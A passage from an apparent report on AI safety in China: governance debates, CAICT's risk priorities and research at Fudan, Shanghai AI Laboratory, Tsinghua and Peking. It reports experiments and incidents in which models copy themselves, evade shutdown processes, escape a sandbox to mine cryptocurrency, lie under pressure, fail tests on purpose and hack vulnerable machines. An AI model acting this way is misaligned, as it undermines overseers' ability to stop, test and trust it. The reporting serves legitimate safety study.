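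He also does not claim that people could govern a superintelligence. He has said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them", and that such machines need restriction and regulation. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness, which he considers unnecessary. He is therefore confident only about governing machines less capable than people, and that confidence depends on governments stopping developers before they go further. The most capable models are still mostly networks trained on enormous amounts of data, which he classes as second-generation AI, and companies have developed them much further without waiting for the third generation.

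### Xue Lan on agile governance

Legislators need years to write a law, but a new kind of AI product can spread in months. Xue's answer is agile governance, in which regulators issue rules quickly, revise them as they see the results, and work with companies instead of treating them as adversaries. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance calls this China's "dual-track" model in its account of the Capitol Hill meeting. The name probably refers to an idea Xue explained at the 2024 Beijing panel, where he compared government policy to two wheels turning at once, one to promote AI and one to regulate its risks.

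Xue describes the method as learning by doing. The government begins with high-level principles, adds foundational regulations and then writes narrower rules as the technology develops. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, apparently the one Xue chairs, issued ethical norms for AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Developers now have to register their models with the authorities and label AI-generated content, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval. China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, as reported in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. Hardly anyone used agents in 2021, so officials writing detailed rules for them then would have had to guess what agents could do.

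The method suits mistakes that a country can recover from. If a labelling rule is badly drafted, some false videos circulate without a label until officials amend it. The method is much less suited to sudden and irreversible harm, because revising a rule after a catastrophe doesn't undo the losses.

In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls China's mixture of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations fragmented, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. He rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later. He wants one law that covers AI from design to retirement, and would then add a "safety valve" allowing the State Council to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems under strict conditions. He admits that Chinese lawyers do not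 agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

Xue and Zhou Hui disagree more about timing than about whether law can work. Agile rules could deal with common failures, and an emergency power could deal with rare ones. Without that power, a regulator that cooperates with companies could still be consulting one when the regulator needed to stop it.

Xue told the 2024 panel that people who intend to do evil will always find a way, whether a model is open or closed, and that biotechnology carries the same risk. He thinks a system that stops individuals and organisations from abusing technology matters more than whether a model is open. He wanted governments, companies and research institutions to build one worldwide, but conceded that this would be hard to put into practice.

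Xue's "safe zones" for Chinese and American researchers are one way to begin. There they would work together on safety technology, systems for monitoring risks, protocols that let systems from both countries operate together, and mutual recognition of standards. A test that a model passed in Shanghai would then also count in California. Xue argued that the real contest is over who can build the most capable and safest systems, and is not between countries.

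Some of this work would be easier to share than the rest. Two laboratories can compare methods for detecting false statements without revealing much, but a joint test of hacking ability would show each side what the other's model can break into. Disagreement over what counts as a danger may be a deeper obstacle, because researchers in a safe zone would have to settle it before they could work on the danger itself. Tsinghua University's CISS published a commentary on why even survival cannot unite humanity if the threat is truly existential, which concludes that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition.

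### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report that proposed how a government regulating step by step could decide what to regulate first. Its four authors judged each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University.

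| Priority | Reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks by chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited in scope, or no threat yet to physical space | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage |

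A regulator with limited staff has reasons to deal with current problems first. Officials can order a company to fix a chatbot that leaks data, but they cannot write a useful technical rule for a machine that nobody has built. The paper ranked loss of control low but did not dismiss it, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

The ranking is harder to defend when the harm is very large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, far worse than a data leak. CAICT's strongest reply would be that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that people can justify any priority with an invented number. This objection is fair, but it also applies to CAICT's own judgement that the likelihood is low.

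Such judgements can go out of date quickly. The issue of AI Safety in China that covered the CAICT report also described a new test of hacking ability from Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. None of the seven frontier models tested could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. By April 2026 the London signatories were describing far more capable systems. The two claims come from different tests and models, but a priority list based on the earlier one would have needed revision within months.

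The ranking therefore depends on good monitoring, and CAICT's record on this is mixed. The safety benchmark it launched in April 2024 tested whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. ChinAI points out that the update for the first quarter of 2025 had results only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. An institute that stops publishing results on power-seeking will struggle to notice, or to show others, that the likelihood has changed. Two CAICT employees had signed the Shanghai statement on deceptive AI only four months before the report came out.

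CAICT did much more on misuse. Alongside the report, it released test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more sophisticated prompts. The report does not cover biological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken about the importance of those risks.

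### Whether talk of extinction is premature

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Chinese officials and technologists were sceptical of American warnings about catastrophe, which some of them saw as typical Western talk or a ploy to hold back Chinese companies. It quoted Jie Cai, who studies human-computer interaction and AI safety at Tsinghua. According to Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), Cai said that many specialists still think AI is at an early stage, and that the industry often ignores discussions of doom and concentrates on capabilities and innovation. Cai was describing the mood among colleagues and did not argue that extinction is impossible.

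Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports a similar mood among engineers at leading Chinese laboratories. Some said an existential threat was distant because the technology is immature. They also said they trail American laboratories by months or more.

Afra Wang, a technology journalist, gave the Times a political explanation. She said the Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones, so it is hard to persuade the Party that something living inside a computer threatens it. Minval quotes her remarks at greater length. Her explanation is a plausible description of official thinking but a weak argument about safety, because a power cut stops only a system that runs in that city, and only if someone notices the problem first. It would also shut down hospitals, and the more a city depends on AI, the more harm switching it off does.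 In the danger Zheng Nanning describes, competitors gradually give up supervision, so there is never a moment when someone would obviously want to switch the AI off.

Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, gave a cultural reason. In Liang's account, Chinese tradition treats people as part of nature, so Chinese people tend to see technology as a companion, while the West has stories like *Frankenstein* in which a creation turns on its maker. This may explain some of the difference in tone, but not why Yao, Huang and Zeng, who come from the same culture, are among those giving the warnings.

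People can also want regulation without fearing extinction. In a survey described by the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese students ranked AI last among possible existential threats to humanity, yet 31% thought the government should regulate it and only 6% thought it should not. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has similar priorities. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's September 2026 essay does not mention extinction. Chen put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second.

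That month, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in Shanghai that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said they may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks, while balancing development against safety.

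Xu's premise is reasonable, since a model that cannot plan a long task will not deceive anyone during one. Ten days after he spoke, Vedomosti reported that OpenAI had suspended training of its most powerful models after tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. That fits his suggestion that American companies see things that Chinese ones do not, but it makes his conclusion look weaker. If the danger appears only in stronger models, a developer that has not yet built one has an unusual opportunity to prepare. Xu also has a commercial interest in his conclusion, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that faster development would need.

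### Where the two camps part

Chinese models have begun to show some of these risks. Thorbecke reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, a sealed test environment, during a cybersecurity test. She also cites a paper, co-written by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Neither case amounts to a loss of control, but they suggest that Chinese models are advanced enough for developers to find early signs of it if they look. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that American laboratories may see more dangerous things, but also that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. Some of the calm may come from a lack of testing.

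Another objection is that the engineers estimate they trail American laboratories by months, so they cannot consistently treat what those laboratories are finding as a distant problem.

People who warn of loss of control can accept nearly all the practical measures that Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo and Xue recommend, and have asked for many of them themselves. But they doubt the underlying assumption that failures will come early, be visible and leave time for repair. The comparison with nuclear power fails here because engineers understand how a reactor works, and a reactor does not behave better during inspections, as a deceptive model might.

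The camps also have different kinds of AI in mind. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in artificial general intelligence but not yet in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to be about as able as a good engineer can reasonably hope that law, supervision and competition will control it, since they control good engineers fairly well. Zeng is thinking of AI far more intelligent than any person, and Xue's method offers no second attempt at controlling AI like that.

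Even so, a person can believe in that danger and still favour governing AI over halting it. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

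Many people in both camps would probably accept Zhou Hui's safety valve, but they would disagree about when to use it. Someone who trusts step-by-step regulation would want evidence of a specific danger before the State Council suspended a project. Zeng, who puts the burden of proof on developers, would keep the project closed until its developer had shown it was safe.

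## Safety research at the universities and state-backed laboratories

Anyone who wants evidence of a specific danger before stopping a project depends on researchers to look for it. In China, most of these researchers work at universities and state-backed laboratories. Since late 2024, they have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, break into networks and deceive the people who question them.

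### Fudan's self-replication experiments

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that keeps running after someone shuts down the original. This matters for loss of control because switching off one machine may no longer stop the system. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 forbid self-replication without explicit human approval and assistance.

Pan Xudong, Yang Min and two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the best-known test in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, to software that let each model operate a computer. They told each model to replicate itself and left it alone. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy with the same functions was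 running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused, and in one failed trial the system shut down its own model by mistake.

OpenAI and Google had recently given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The Fudan team suspected that the companies' tests had not brought out everything the models could do, and complained that the companies had published too little about their methods for anyone to check. The team could not test those models for self-replication itself, because outsiders cannot obtain the parameters of a closed model, and a "copy" that still depended on OpenAI's servers would stop if OpenAI turned them off.

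A larger study followed in March 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models ten trials each, and 11 models replicated themselves at least once. The task was somewhat harder than before because the copy had to run in a separate environment. A large model from the French company Mistral and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model each succeeded in 70% of their trials, the highest rate. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

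Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in five of ten trials could have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A model that would succeed one time in four has a 6% chance of failing all ten trials, so a few of the 21 models that never succeeded may also be able to copy themselves. But a few genuine successes are enough to support the main claim that some widely available models can do so.

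Critics mostly accepted that claim but questioned its importance. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the 2024 task rather trivial because it took about thirty steps of a kind that language models already do well. The reviewer also pointed out that METR's standard for autonomous replication is much higher, since it requires a system to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power. The Fudan team did not test this. In a forum thread named after the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Joseph Miller objected that the system could copy itself only within a machine it had already been given. This was true of the ten counted trials. The team had first run the experiment across two computers, then moved to a single isolated one as a precaution.

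The 2024 paper's claims about survival are weaker. In its shutdown scenario, the researchers added code that instructed the system to replicate when it received a signal to stop. The system was following that instruction, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would resist shutdown by itself. The 2025 paper reports some cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being asked. Those cases are more worrying, but all the success rates given above come from trials in which the researchers had ordered the model to replicate. Neither experiment supports the 2024 paper's warning that AI systems would "form an AI species" and collude against humans.

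### Replication after Fudan

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group, published tests of the step that Miller found missing, in which models had to break into other computers before installing a copy there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and that of OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. The researchers had told the models to replicate and deliberately made the target machines vulnerable.

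Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes this as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, which overlooks Fudan's work. The break-in was the new part. Closed models cannot access their own parameters, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. The 81% figure therefore measures how well Claude can hack a weak machine and set up another company's model on it.

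Jeff Watkins, a consultant, told Live Science he doubted that the largest models could currently spread this way, given the resources they need. Moving such large files would also attract attention on a monitored network. He worried more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

None of this shows how often an agent would copy itself without being asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on realistic operating tasks and assessed the ability to replicate separately from the risk. It measured how often an agent made more copies than it should, and how many.

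Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same measures in February 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents keep a service available while an outside process kept shutting down its running copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up an independent copy beyond the reach of that process in 70% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made extra copies in 80% of trials, but always where the process would shut them down again.

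A human administrator with the same job might also start a fresh copy somewhere safe, so this is poor evidence that Claude wants to survive and better evidence that an agent may resist shutdown just to finish its work. The models were also fairly old by then. In December 2025, according to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba described a case closer to what people fear, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

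### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

The self-replication test is one part of a much broader programme. In 2024, safety was still not among the laboratory's stated priorities, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, although the laboratory had already published a set of safety questions for language models. In July 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, meaning harm from institutions failing to keep up with the technology. Its definition of loss of control includes systems actively undermining their overseers and people gradually giving up oversight, the danger Zheng Nanning described.

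Evaluators assess a risk by asking where a model will operate, who or what poses the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code is less dangerous if it runs offline in a hospital than if any criminal can use it over the internet.

The framework then sets two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines is in the yellow zone, and its developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who uses it. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

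Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones for the first time, with the following results.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
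| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

No model reached a red zone. The colours are easy for officials to understand, but they depend on where the laboratory drew its lines, and a model just below a yellow line is hardly safer than one just above it.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the report a significant step forward and said that earlier Chinese work had paid little attention to strategic deception or weapons. It still considered Chinese evaluation far less mature than British and American work. The methods were similar, though, and the Shanghai researchers used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute.

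### Cyberattacks

The February 2026 update reports the laboratory's newest cyber results. It lists Zhou Bowen among its authors and cites his AI-45° Law as its guide. Liu and colleagues built 32 simulated targets of four kinds. The simplest was a single computer with one known flaw. Another kind mixed vulnerable computers with sound ones, and a third required the attacker to get through one computer to reach the next. The last kind had a working firewall. A model had five attempts at each target.

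The table gives the seven highest scores among the ten models tested, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two middle kinds of target count for 30% of the overall score each, and the other two for 20% each.

| Model | One flaw | Mixed network | Chain | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
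| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

The best Chinese model's score was a little over half of Claude's. Every model scored lower on the mixed networks than on single computers, though GPT-5.2's drop was slight, and none completed the full chain of attacks. Many older tests effectively reveal to the model that every target has a flaw, so they probably overstate what it could do on a real network.

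The report says in one sentence that no model got past any of the firewalls, but its scores show one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax. The overall scores add up only if those successes are real. That sentence may be left over from the laboratory's earlier test, in which every model failed.

Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored 0.012, far below the scores of much smaller models. It may have refused to attack or worked badly with the test software, so the low score does not prove that it lacked the skill. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get stronger performance from a model than they did.

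They concluded that the threat from autonomous high-level cyberattacks remained low, but they had stopped adding models at the end of January 2026, less than three months before the London statement.

The laboratory also worked on defence. One AI agent attacked a system and another repaired it, in repeated rounds, which raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30%. A repair counted only if the service still worked afterwards, because an agent could otherwise block attacks by disabling the service.

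### Biology and deception

The update includes no new biological tests, so the laboratory's most recent biological results date from July 2025. For those results, its researchers asked models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, tested their knowledge of dangerous organisms and chemicals, and checked whether they refused harmful requests. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study of the threats before deciding.

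Such tests measure a model's knowledge, which is only a rough guide to how much it helps a user (its "uplift"). Liu and colleagues admit that they rely on benchmark scores in some areas because they lack uplift studies. Other Chinese researchers are working on prevention, including protein-design models that are harder to misuse, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

The laboratory has done more on deception. In one test, it asks a model a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. A model that tells a researcher that a drug failed its trial but tells a customer that it passed has lied, whereas a model that was simply wrong would give both people the same answer. In the 2025 tests, about 83% of models gave in to the pressure, and more capable models were not reliably more honest.

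In another experiment, researchers told models to get a particular low score on a general knowledge exam. The models that were best at following instructions tended to be best at failing on purpose. This bears on Yao's warning about deception, because a model that can fail on command could also hide a dangerous ability from its testers. But the researchers requested the low scores, so the experiment does not show that a model would fail on purpose without being asked.

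In the newest experiment, Liu and colleagues investigated where dishonesty in models might come from. They retrained four open-weight models on ordinary, good-quality instructions mixed with varying shares of wrong medical answers, then tested the models' honesty on subjects unrelated to medicine. Reducing the share of wrong answers helped somewhat, but even at 1%, the rate of dishonest answers was about 30 percentage points higher than before in one Qwen model and about 24 points higher in a ByteDance model.

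Both figures compare the retrained model with the original, but retraining on good data alone might also have changed its honesty slightly. Even so, the result casts doubt on the view that engineers can repair faults as they appear. A company that retrains a model for a hospital would check its medical answers, but might not think to check whether it had started lying about other things.

### Tsinghua and Peking University

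Yao's team at Tsinghua presented its own safety benchmarks and a system for automated evaluation at the closed-door session in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. Automation is attractive because new models appear faster than people can test them by hand. Software, often another AI model, usually writes the test questions and grades the answers, so the evaluation misses problems that the software fails to recognize.

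Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance does not describe the benchmarks' design or report any model's score in its account of the session. Yao told the audience that safety work earns trust through open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. By that standard, whether outside researchers can run the tests matters more than the presentation. Xu Wei, deputy director of IIIS, also spoke about benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature a developer's safety practices are.

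Other groups at Tsinghua work on more immediate problems. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Tsinghua researchers and the financial technology company Ant Group published a security framework that covers five layers of the life cycle of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

The alignment group at Peking University, led by Yang Yaodong, studies how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. One of its ideas is weak-to-strong correction, in which a small model learns to correct the answers of a larger one. The small model is easier to train and inspect, and it gives people some influence over the large one. The method depends on the small model recognising the large model's mistakes, a limitation similar to Zeng's doubt that human feedback would work on a superintelligence.

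In 2025 Ji Jiaming and others in the group published DeceptionBench, a test that compares a model's belief, its written reasoning and its final answer. A response counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the belief but the answer contradicts it. This helps distinguish a lie from confusion, but only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the test in its retraining experiments. Training on faulty code, mathematics or medical answers made all four models more deceptive, and subtle errors sometimes did as much damage as serious ones. This is a problem for developers because people checking the data are most likely to miss subtle errors.

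Zeng's institute in Beijing has taken a broader approach. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with Zeng as last author, divides AI risk into 94 dimensions. Covering so many makes evaluators less likely to overlook a danger, but each dimension is probably tested less thoroughly than in Shanghai's simulated networks.

### How large the field is

Concordia AI published its latest survey of Chinese safety research in July 2026. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, is a useful baseline because it explains its counting rules. It found an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier model safety over six months, up from six a month in the previous seven months. Alignment was the most popular subject. Comparatively little work addressed interpreting how large models function, although Huang and his co-authors had put that problem first on their list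 of dangers in 2021.

The survey identified 11 key research groups. Each had to have a researcher listed among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three relevant papers. Most of the groups were in universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Shanghai AI Laboratory represented the state-backed laboratories, and the company groups included ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. But Microsoft is American, and researchers based in the United States had done ByteDance's safety work, so Chinese companies contributed even less inside China than the list suggests.

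These numbers measure activity but not quality or cost. They also exclude companies' unpublished work and studies of smaller models, though some of those studies are relevant to safety. An institute that runs one expensive test of a dangerous ability gets the same credit as one that publishes a minor improvement to a training method.

The division of labour has probably changed since 2024. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The next month, Concordia AI and Z.ai, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua, published a risk framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai.

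### Computing power, access and priorities

China is short of advanced chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an AI industry that has to build around the shortage, and safety teams presumably compete with product teams for the same machines. The Fudan group began with mid-range hardware and compressed versions of its two models. Its larger study used a server with eight A800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. That server can run a 70-billion-parameter model, but it is far too small to train a frontier model and observe dangerous behaviour as it develops.

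Chinese researchers also have limited access to the strongest models, a problem that money would not solve. Liu and colleagues could send questions to GPT-5.2 and Claude but could not retrain them, so their experiments on the origins of dishonesty cover only open-weight models. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so if a dangerous ability appears first in an American laboratory's internal model, Chinese researchers will probably learn of it from the company or from the news.

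Benchmarks also need maintenance, which brings less prestige than launching them. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* examined whether the makers of three Chinese safety benchmarks had maintained them. One of the three makers was CAICT, whose later results covered only hallucination.

The small amount of safety research reflects institutes' choices as well as shortages. Logogram points out that BAAI has published little safety research despite Huang's warnings, and Concordia AI's 2024 survey describes more than twenty notable papers but credits none to BAAI. A small team at Fudan needed only two freely available models and one server for an experiment that people were still debating more than a year later, and BAAI has the resources for many experiments of that size.

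## How the institutes take part in Chinese policy

An experiment at Fudan can affect what Chinese developers do only after it reaches the officials who write the rules. Professors bring research to these officials by lecturing to the Politburo, sitting on expert committees, helping to write technical standards, publishing draft laws and meeting foreign counterparts where diplomats cannot. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China. The Party also influences the universities, because their presidents are generally Party officials and keep research in line with national goals.

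### Lectures, committees and draft laws

The Politburo holds occasional study sessions at which an expert briefs the country's top leaders. Zheng Nanning spoke at the April 2025 session, which was only the second on AI. In the official readout, the leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". It is unclear how much of this came from Zheng. Because the leaders chose the subject, the session is better evidence of their interest in it than of his influence on their views.

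Expert committees work more slowly but produce documents of their own. The science ministry's AI governance committee, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms in 2021 that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Zeng Yi is also a member. The norms put human control into an official text years before regulators did much about it. Regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and the safety assessments they required for generative AI were mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output.

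Legal scholars write draft laws hoping that legislators will borrow from them. Three groups have done this for AI, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University. The first two turned to extreme risks in spring 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The Academy's scholars want developers to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophes that begin with a loss of control or a chain of failures, and to take technical measures against it. Those at the University of Political Science and Law argue that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". The two groups are not fully independent, since many of the University's guest experts also helped write the Academy's draft.

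The Nanjing draft, published on 9 April 2026, is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others. It would ban a few uses, such as terrorism and the manipulation of minors, and leave most of the detail to later regulations. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) also describes two state media articles from that month whose writers opposed a unified AI law. One wrote that conditions were "not ripe", and the other that such a law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but this research does not commit the government to a date or to any of the scholars' clauses, and this channel has so far produced the least.

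Universities advise on AI policy and must also follow it. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. An earlier draft had required this only "where conditions permit".

### Semi-official diplomacy

Besides its Track II talks with Brookings, CISS co-hosted a workshop with Xue's institute, I-AIIG, on how countries should prepare for a crisis caused by advanced AI. The workshop took place alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and their partners included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford research groups.

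Chinese participants also bring ideas home from such meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks setting risk thresholds at which they would have to act. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. In December, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry issued its own safety commitments, and 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that foreign ideas spread better in China when a domestic body adopts them. But companies that sign the domestic pledge may also be doing what the ministry expects, and signing is weak evidence of how seriously they will test their models.

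### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of the same contacts. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several Chinese scientists wanted an equivalent. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea. In the following months, new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

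CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
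- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

Unlike the other institutes, CCID has little to do with AI and mostly supports industry associations. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide such support, or to argue for development among so many safety specialists.

With a network, the government did not have to choose between the rival candidates or build a new agency, and it stayed free to decide later who should regulate frontier models. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing institutions. The timing probably mattered too, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, and a national institute with the power to test models might have seemed likely to hold back a company that the leadership was celebrating. The disadvantage is that if no member tests a dangerous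 model, no single member is accountable for the failure.

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. A document from the launch also differs between the two languages. The English version calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. The English wording is more demanding because setting a threshold requires someone to define a level of danger in advance.

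CnAISDA has mostly organised meetings. On 26 July 2025 it hosted a plenary session at WAIC in Shanghai with Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Bengio and David Patterson. There, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of new safety commitments, together with Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. They build on the industry alliance's pledge of December 2024 and add sections on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). One of the opening speakers ran a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the Commission might be CnAISDA's patron in government. The speech is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

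The closed-door dialogue of 18 July 2026, which Yao opened, was smaller and more technical. Xue spoke about how to assess countries' AI capabilities. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what AI safety institutes are for.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. By comparison, Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's telephone number and address, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying of CISS wrote that CnAISDA had "government support", but its exact relationship to the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mainly to have a seat in international discussions. American participation was likely to be difficult, partly because the United States has put BAAI on a trade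 blacklist.

CnAISDA may lose even its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation that China is promoting will replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. This had not clearly happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA still described itself as representing China.

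### Standards and the rules for agents

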